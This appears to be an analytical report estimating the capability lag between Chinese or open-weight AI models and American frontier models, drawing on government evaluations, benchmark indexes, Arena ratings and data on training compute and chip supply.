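Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When CAISI tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On PortBench, a private test, GLM-5.2 scored 42, well below both Opus 4.8 at 61 and the older Opus 4.6 at 60.

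CAISI tried to get good results from the Chinese model, GLM-5.2. It ran the compressed version that Z.ai appeared to serve to customers, with the settings Z.ai recommended. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower. It tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public doesn't get those versions, so the gap CAISI measured in what the models can do may differ from the gap in what ordinary customers can do with them.

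### British tests of hacking ability

AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones because the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before current hacking abilities are available without safeguards. Developers can monitor customers and block misuse while a model is closed, but not once anyone can download its weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, both Chinese, with closed American ones, so it is in effect also a comparison between the countries.

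AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that require a decade or more of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into and move through without help. The main range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

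| Chinese model | Test | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, separate tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | worse than Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity overall | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

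AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The upper end fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. The estimated lag for V4 Pro on the separate tasks may also be slightly too low. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, places V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to eight months.

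The decline since 2025 is harder to check, because the earlier figures come from internal tests of models that AISI did not name. It is at least consistent with GLM-5.2's results, and CAISI independently matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model. AISI also repeated the comparison with more tasks and 20 times as much text for the models to work with, and found the same closest American models.

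It is unclear why the lag is longer on the simulated network. AISI regards that result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not carry out a long plan. Clark suspects that open models can look strong but are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. Clark's company competes with the developers of these models, though the same suspicion is common among people with no such interest.

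### Kimi K3 and its successor

GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open models would match those gains. The first chance to test this came with Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16.

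Kimi K3 still trailed the most capable American models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 17 of the simulated network's 32 steps, while they averaged 28.5. It was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, which averaged 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of ten attempts, whereas the two best American models had done so in six and seven. The other test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the source of the 32 and 76 percent scores that newspapers reported.

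The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, but the ExploitBench scores give a minimum. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 evaluation, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent. Both models came out in April, and Kimi K3 matched neither, so it was at least about three months behind on this benchmark. The gap could be much larger, since neither institute has published ExploitBench scores for the American models of late 2025 and early 2026.

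The testers called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3's rating for hacking ability is based only on the 41 ExploitBench tasks and has a wide margin of error. Scores on the same benchmark can also vary between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in this assessment but 21 percent in the one CAISI had published two weeks earlier.

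Neither institute appears to have published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro by early December 2026. Franzen describes that model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the July assessment is the closest official evidence on it. The latest government estimate of the gap in overall capability, as opposed to hacking, is still the six months estimated for GLM-5.2.

### The dispute over the V4 Pro result

The eight-month figure attracted more criticism than the others. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) argued that V4 Pro's low rating came from three of the nine tests: the cybersecurity benchmark, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The scores support this. V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on those three tests. On the other six, it averaged 88 percent to Opus 4.6's 87 and was ahead on four. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one test each, so among the nine tests V4 Pro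 took, the three that Brand and Lambert named carry half the total weight, while the three mathematics tests share a fifth.

CAISI replies that it had committed to its tests in advance and did not pick them for their results. That answers the suspicion of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that these tests, in these proportions, represent AI capability in general. A better argument for giving them weight is that four of the other six, GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests, could barely have shown a difference, because all three models in the table scored at least 90 percent on them.

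Another problem is that outsiders can't inspect PortBench's tasks, so they can't check the 44 percent figure themselves. CAISI has promised a detailed description. ARC-AGI-2 is less of a problem because an independent foundation wrote its puzzles. Brand and Lambert object that CAISI scored the puzzles differently from the public leaderboard. But CAISI used the same rule for every model, so this affects comparisons with the leaderboard more than comparisons within the table.

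The cybersecurity score is the least well-supported number in the evaluation. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and estimated the rest with its statistical model. It marked the score as imputed but did not report how many challenges V4 Pro had attempted. The imputation adds no evidence beyond those attempts, yet the score represents a whole domain. AISI put V4 Pro five months behind on the separate tasks, a smaller gap than CAISI's overall figure, and at least seven months behind on the simulated network. Judging by those results, CAISI's low score may be somewhat harsh, but there is no sign that it is badly wrong.

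Brand and Lambert also criticize the programming tests used by CAISI and in Epoch AI's index. These tests give the model a command line, a simple loop and a fixed budget of text. Professional programmers use models inside much more complex software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in it. Simple set-ups can make all models look worse than they are. As evidence, they cite the translation of about a million lines of source code for Bun, a programming tool. Benchmark results would suggest that current models can't do this kind of translation.

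To check its set-up for errors, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which is good evidence that the model was running properly. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, and V4 Pro fell behind mainly on other kinds of work, so the check does little to answer the complaint about programming. It is unclear whether better software would shrink the lag, because it would help the American models too. AISI thinks its own similar approach slightly underestimates open models. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert thinks they are.

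Another objection is that CAISI called V4 Pro more cost-efficient than American models of similar ability after comparing it with only one, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. CAISI had excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers bill, and only GPT-5.4 mini was left. Excluding the more expensive models tended to work against V4 Pro, because its cost advantage over them can be much larger. When AISI compared it with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

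The most obvious objection to CAISI's results is that it is part of the US government, and the US is one of the two competitors. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and a government with that aim might prefer to find a long lag. But CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese developers, on price and on GLM-5.2's hacking ability. It ran V4 Pro from the model's public weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests. AISI's separate results also offer some reassurance, although Britain is a close American ally and the two institutes work together.

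Other estimates suggest that any bias is modest. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 Pro was at most six months behind. The ECI puts Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released the same month, at 5.0 to 6.4 months behind, and DeepSeek considered that model about equal to V4 Pro on public agentic benchmarks. CAISI's estimate of eight months is high for spring 2026, about two months above the top of these estimates.

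## Why leaderboards, company reports and private tests give different gaps

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, puts the same model 2.2 months behind, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both figures could be right, because they come from different tests combined in different ways. Other widely quoted gaps are not measured in months.

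### Percentages of a rating

The best-known percentages come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *AI Index Report 2025* put the best American model 9.3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 percent ahead in February 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026* put the lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and concluded that the gap "has effectively closed."

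These are percentages of a rating on Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings on the same kind of Elo scale that CAISI uses. If one model is Δ points above another, the share of comparisons it should win is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

In February 2025 the best American model had 1,385 points and the best Chinese one 1,362, according to The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption*. With a 23-point lead, the American model should win about 53 percent of comparisons. Dividing 23 by 1,362 gives the 1.7 percent. As with the ECI, the percentage depends on where the scale starts. With the same user votes, the gap would be 1 percent if every rating were 1,000 points higher and 6.4 percent if every rating were 1,000 points lower.

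| Date | Comparison | Points | Percent | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 over Vicuna-13B | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| January 2024 | US over China | 103 | 9.3% | 64% |
| February 2025 (2025 edition) | US over China | 23 | 1.7% | 53% |
| February 2025 (2026 edition) | US over China | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | US over China | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The 103 points are from Voronoi's chart *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which is based on the 2025 edition. In the first row, Vicuna-13B, a small open model clearly weaker than GPT-4, was only 15 percent behind it, so even a large difference in ability can look small as a percentage. The 2026 edition highlights that the US–China gap has stayed "in the single digits," but almost any gap would on this scale.

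The two editions also give different gaps for February 2025, 23 points in the older one and five in the newer. This may be because the newer edition uses Arena's ratings as they stood in March 2026, adjusted for the style of the answers. The 18-point difference is nearly half the gap in March 2026.

A gap in Arena points can be roughly converted into months. GPT-4 had 1,322 points in May 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 in March 2026, a rise of 5.3 points a month. At that rate, the 39 points by which ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview trailed Opus 4.6 equal about seven months. From February 2025, when OpenAI's o1 led with 1,405 points, to March 2026, the top score rose by 7.5 points a month, which makes the gap about five months. The data behind "effectively closed" are therefore consistent with a lag of five to seven months, similar to the ECI's for early 2026.

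Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026 and about 3 percent in October. The change is more informative than either number, because moving the scale's zero point would change both percentages by nearly the same factor. If the scale stayed the same between those months, the gap in points roughly halved. It may not have, since the gap on another popular index quadrupled in a single week of October just because its tests had changed.

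### Three verdicts on Kimi K3

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The three American models were one to seven weeks old, so the results looked like parity, except against Fable 5.

scaling01 went through the list and found 12 tests of vision, 12 of agentic work, eight of programming and three of knowledge and reasoning. None covered long documents, hacking, biology or chemistry, and there was hardly any serious mathematics. These results support the claim that K3 was about as good as recent American models at programming, but they can't show that it was as good overall. A company is free to choose which benchmarks to publish, and it would be odd if Moonshot had chosen the ones that made K3 look bad.

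On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. That puts the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months, or about 1.5 by interpolation. A line through the record-setting models gives 2.9 months. The index is a weighted average of test scores, and in July agentic tasks and short programming problems made up 58 percent of the weight. scaling01 thinks the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability. That seems fair, though everyday usefulness may be nearly all that matters to a company that wants a model to fix software bugs.

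K3 ranks much lower on the ECI, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months by the line. scaling01 based an early estimate of K3's score on competition and research mathematics, chess puzzles, factual recall, science questions and some agentic work. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

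The two indexes usually agree closely enough for scaling01 to write a formula that converts one into the other. From K3's Artificial Analysis score, the formula predicted 158.3 ECI points, but the score calculated from benchmark results was 155.5. The prediction was higher because K3 was unusually strong on the kind of work that Artificial Analysis tested. The 2.8-point difference equals 2.4 months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's data from September put K3 at 157.3, which is closer to the prediction but still between the same two American models.

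The ECI is the better guide to how far behind K3 was in general, because it covers more kinds of ability. Its weights also come from the data rather than from someone's judgment, although someone still has to choose the tests.

There is also some evidence that K3 was less useful for agentic work than its scores implied. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, combined four tests of programming, web research and customer service, and K3 scored higher than Fable 5. The firm's own staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software, but largely to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones, because developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble the test.

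### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the change of tests

Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, came out on October 23 and scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, eleven points more than K3, according to Schock (2026) in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model, or model about to become open-weight, had ever scored so well against the frontier.

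Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index. Opus 5.5 still had 58 points, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46. The gap grew from three points to 12, though neither model had changed. GPT-6 Astra, which had been two points behind K3.1 Pro, was now 11 points ahead.

The published scores show where most of the new gap comes from. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights and marks which tests are private. Multiplying each difference in scores by the weight of the test gives its share of the 12 points:

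| Test | Private | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | Yes | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

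These four tests have half the weight and account for at least 11 of the 12 points. Three of them test science or expert knowledge. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67 percent, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical work at a command line and stayed in the index.

Much of the gap probably exists because K3.1 Pro is worse at science than at operating a computer, and the new version gives science more weight. The gap doesn't clearly show that the model was trained to do well on public tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already added private tests in September "to prevent gaming," and 60 percent of the October index relies on tasks or answers that developers can't see. But more than half of the 12 points come from two tests that aren't private. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers had less reason to prepare for it, but HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version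 of an exam that the index had used for some time.

Moonshot's own benchmarks showed K3.1 Pro roughly level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Moonshot's figure for Terminal-Bench 4.0 as 65.7 percent, slightly below what Artificial Analysis measured, so the company didn't inflate its score on that test. The same report covers Agent Arena, which ranks models by whether real users praise them or complain during work sessions, how often users have to correct them, and how often their commands fail. After 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

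Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index on the same day as the new Intelligence Index, to compare models over time. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the index uses item response theory, as the ECI does, so adding a hard test should not by itself lower every score. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model was 52 days behind Fable 5.1 on this index. Fable 5, released on June 9, scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The bracket method used earlier for the ECI puts the lag between 1.7 and 4.5 months.

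A gap of a few months can correspond to a large difference in scores. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Fable 5.2 and 14 points ahead of Amazon's Ergo, and Raschka counted each gap as about three months.

### Public and private benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on LessWrong when DeepSeek V4 was new, is the most thorough attempt to separate public from private tests, covering nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Counting only Chinese open models made almost no difference for any date since July 2024.

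The study divides each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures the time from when the first closed model reaches a step to when the first open model does. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to reach several steps, on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open model to reach them, on January 20, 2025, so each of those steps gives a gap of 4.3 months. The study records these gaps under January 2025, the date of the open model, and draws smoothed curves through about 110 such data points.

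Testers don't run every model on every benchmark, so the first open model recorded at a given step may not be the first that could have reached it. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the steps and rejected those where a missing model would probably have changed the result. The human authors overruled it in some cases, always to restore a data point.

The study's gaps tend to be longer than the newest model's lag in the sense used here, because the study also counts older gaps that the model is the first open one to close. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored about 40 or 50 percent on an official run of ARC-AGI-2. In the discussion below the post, one of the authors agreed that this would give gaps of five months, for steps that American models had reached in November 2025, and of eight or nine months, for lower steps that they had reached earlier. V4 Pro's lag on release day would be five months. Counting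 the older gaps as well makes the study's figures comparable over time.

People who run private benchmarks don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they usually rent the open model from an outside host that promises not to keep data. These hosts sometimes run models with subtle faults that a tester may not notice.

Some developers also have access to the private questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. To test a closed model on ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation has to send the puzzles to the model's developer. If either kind of access helped American developers, their models reached some steps earlier than they would have without it. FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and their harder versions make up four of the eight private benchmarks.

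The last problem is that the first model to reach a step is more likely than others to have scored above its true level by luck. This can happen on both sides, but testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of an early lucky score. All three problems would make the private lag look longer than it is.

The public lag has the opposite problem. When test questions end up in a model's training data (contamination), the model can score well by remembering answers. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a test. Neither practice is unique to Chinese developers. According to Stanford HAI, critics accused Meta in 2025 of tuning versions of Llama 4 for leaderboards and perhaps training on test data, which Meta disputed. But according to the study, open-model developers probably do more of this, and large American companies probably rely more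 on feedback from paying customers. The public scores are also of lower quality. On Humanity's Last Exam, every time an open model was the first to reach a step, the score came from the model's own developer.

The difference between five months and nine isn't a reliable measure of contamination, because the two sets of benchmarks also test different things. The public set is heavy on school and competition mathematics and multiple-choice exams, while the private set includes trick questions, visual puzzles, research mathematics and long programming tasks. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning are private, so the study can't show whether open models do worse on them because the questions are secret or because the models are bad at reasoning. The results on the new Intelligence Index suggest that subject matter explains a good part of the difference.

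Contamination can also distort a lag without changing who is ahead. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the quality of AI models from benchmark scores to measure how fast prices were falling. Excluding the benchmarks with signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost identical (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to move the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year. A lag in months depends on those distances, so an unchanged ranking does not show that the lag is accurate.

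The 17-benchmark study suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the lag is even longer in real work than on private tests. SemiAnalysis's preference for Fable over a model with higher scores is consistent with this, but SemiAnalysis is only one office, and its staff may just have been used to Anthropic's tools.

### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

Analysts disagree even about the direction since early 2025. In the 17-benchmark study the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. CAISI's chart also shows it growing. Artificial Analysis's indexes and SemiAnalysis's tests point the other way. Here are some of the figures, with lags in months at release:

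| Measure | December 2024 to May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | DeepSeek-R1: 1.1–4.3 | Kimi K3: 4.4–5.3 |
| Arena | DeepSeek-R1: 5 points | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview: 39 points |
| Intelligence Index, from *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek-V3: 9.8 | GLM-5.2: 3.4 |
| Progress Index, from Raschka | DeepSeek-R1: 4.3 | Kimi K3: 3.1; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 2.1 |
| Agentic and reasoning tests, from Cloutier and colleagues | R1, May update: 8.5 | Kimi K2.6: 4.8; GLM-5.2: 6.0 |

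Much of the disagreement is about whether to start measuring the lag with DeepSeek-V3 or with the much better R1, released 25 days later. The lag starts long and shrinks if measured from V3, but starts short and grows if measured from R1.

Cloutier and colleagues make a similar choice, though less obviously. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. They report that the time has halved with each era, but a trend based on only three eras is easily undermined by doubt about one of them. They measure the second era from o1 in September 2024 to R1's update in May 2025, a gap of 8.5 months, because the original R1 fell 12 points short of o1 on their combined score. If they had counted the original R1 as a match, the gap would have been 4.3 months, and the third era's gap of 4.8 to six months would be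 an increase.

The Progress Index is a harder case because it also starts with R1 and still shows a decline. But its starting figure also depends heavily on small differences in score. R1's lag of 130 days is counted from the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, so R1 scored no higher than the better of those two. Had R1 scored slightly higher, the lag would probably have been counted from o1's full release in December and been about one month. The lag would then have risen from one month to three before falling to two. On the ECI, a slightly lower score could have lengthened R1's lag, since R1 was only three points above o1-mini.

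Excluding R1, the measures differ less than they seem to. For Chinese models released between April and July 2026, the ECI, SemiAnalysis and the public half of the 17-benchmark study all give a gap of around four to six months. Only the Artificial Analysis indexes give a clearly smaller one. The evidence that the gap is growing or shrinking is weak, and Chinese developers may well have gained ground in agentic work while losing some in mathematics and science.

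Extrapolating these trends has not worked well so far. In June 2026, the AI company Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) drew a line, with some humor, through lags on the Intelligence Index and projected that they would reach zero around December 3. On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. It was still 11 to 12 points behind on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but the same method showed them never catching up on the ECI.

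### Models that developers hold back

Because these lags count from public releases, they miss the time when only the developer has a model. The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had from February 24, 2026, though perhaps not in its final form. Anthropic launched it on April 7 through a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, its closest public equivalent and possibly a smaller model trained from it, came out on June 9. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, against 160 for Fable 5. If that is right, Anthropic had a model about as good as Fable 5 for three and a half months before the general public could buy one.

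This did not affect the published lag of Kimi K3. That lag counts back to the American models that K3 matched, and on the ECI K3 was well below Mythos Preview. What would affect it is the date on which OpenAI's staff first had GPT-5.4 Pro, which isn't public. In general, the lag between the dates on which two companies first had equally good models is

$$\text{internal lag} = \text{public lag} + \text{American delay} - \text{Chinese delay}$$

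where each delay is the time from a working model to its release. If both sides wait equally long, the public lag is right. scaling01 believes that American companies do much more safety testing and that this might add about a month. Chinese developers rarely reveal when their models were ready either, so nobody outside the companies can do the sum properly.

The choice of date matters more for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, so if Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are about equal, Moonshot had passed both by October 23. That was 4.5 months after the release of Fable 5, 6.5 months after the launch of Mythos Preview and eight months after Anthropic's staff got access to it. All three are defensible measures of how long China took to match that level of ability. The eight-month figure is probably the most relevant to how quickly Chinese researchers can reproduce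 an American advance, and the 4.5-month figure to what customers can buy.

Holding models back could also create a false trend, but only if the delays change over time. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays are not new, since OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as they assume, the wait until Fable 5 was 114 days. Judging by those two cases, American delays have become shorter. The public lag would then overstate how much China has caught up since 2023 only if Chinese delays had shortened by even more.

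scaling01 suspected the opposite in July: that K3 looked so close to the frontier because Anthropic and OpenAI had presumably finished Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 but were holding them back while the rules for releasing such models were unclear. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1. If it was in fact ready by mid-July, the model that K3.1 Pro nearly equaled in October had existed for more than three months, rather than the 52 days one gets from the release dates.

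## Chips and training compute on each side

The lags so far compare finished models. In the computing power used to make those models, the American lead is much larger.

### How to estimate training compute

Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. During training, working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. The total is therefore

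$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in training.

Many large models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them (the active parameters) for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

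$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Epoch AI has 3.4 × 10²⁴. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, such as the operations by which a model compares tokens with one another. If V3 used all its parameters for every token, the same training would have taken 18 times as much computing power.

The same formula can estimate the amount of training text from the compute and model size. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking at 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. For a model with 22 billion active parameters, that implies about 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba's model is smaller than DeepSeek's but was trained on more than twice as much text.

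Estimates of training compute are more reliable for Chinese models than for American ones. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can count their parameters, and their developers often report how many tokens they used. The leading American companies usually disclose neither number. Epoch AI labels its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 "confident" but not its estimate for GPT-5, and it has no estimate for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates leave out experiments and failed attempts, as does the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported as V3's training cost.

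### Less compute, similar scores

The table uses Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, in which the ECI scores differ slightly from later versions.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
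| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

Kimi K2 Thinking came out 32 months after GPT-4 and scored 19 points higher, using a fifth of the training compute. Measured by the time since an American model first reached the same level, it was more than 32 months behind in training compute and about seven months behind in capability.

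GPT-5 is a fairer comparison because it was three months old when Kimi K2 Thinking came out. It took about 16 times as much compute to train. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a 16-fold difference equals about two years of growth, which is still far more than seven months.

Much of the improvement since GPT-4 comes from better methods that developers in both countries use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a sparse model like the leading Chinese ones, scored 14 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a quarter of the compute.

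Reinforcement learning is another way to improve a model with little additional training compute. The model attempts problems, and the training program rewards successful attempts. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further in this way. That added less than a fifth to the total training compute but raised the ECI score by more than five months' worth of progress at the frontier. However, R1 needs more compute for each answer because it writes out long reasoning first.

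Developers who come second also need fewer experiments. Once OpenAI released o1, its competitors knew that o1's kind of reasoning was worth pursuing, even though OpenAI had not published the method. They can also learn from published research and distillation.

There is weak evidence that Chinese developers also use compute more efficiently than their American contemporaries. Qwen3-235B Thinking scored almost six points higher than gpt-oss-120b, which came out 11 days later and took about the same compute, but the two models' margins of error overlap and gpt-oss-120b was not OpenAI's best model. Efficiency also varies widely among American companies. GPT-5 scored higher than xAI's Grok 4 with about an eighth of the estimated compute. If the figure for Grok 4 is even roughly right, compute is a poor guide to which of two recent models is better.

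A more specific case for Chinese efficiency concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with the others. In its original form, attention requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, credits Chinese developers with reducing the complexity of these calculations about tenfold. He thinks they looked for more efficient methods because they had fewer chips. That is plausible, but American companies can also use any method that DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes, and can run it on many more chips.

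### Who has the chips

Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same theoretical speed. The H100 went on sale in 2022.

About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes chips made in China. The estimate relies on customs records, which are useful because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

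China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, and Google alone at about 25 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of those would raise it to between 8 and 9 percent, with uncertainty about smuggling giving a range of 7 to 13 percent.

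*Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted over 500 large systems from public data and put the American share at about 75 percent and China's at 15. But Chinese owners disclose little, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on China's verified systems as a lower bound. The estimates put American AI computing power at five to 15 times China's. They leave out of China's total the chips that Chinese companies rent in places such as Malaysia, so the gap in what companies can use is probably somewhat smaller.

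The gap is wider in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also more than six times as powerful on average. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's margins of error.

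Neither Nvidia's nor Huawei's output is a national total. Nvidia sells to customers around the world, and China has other chip designers, such as Cambricon and Hygon. American companies also use chips other than Nvidia's. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

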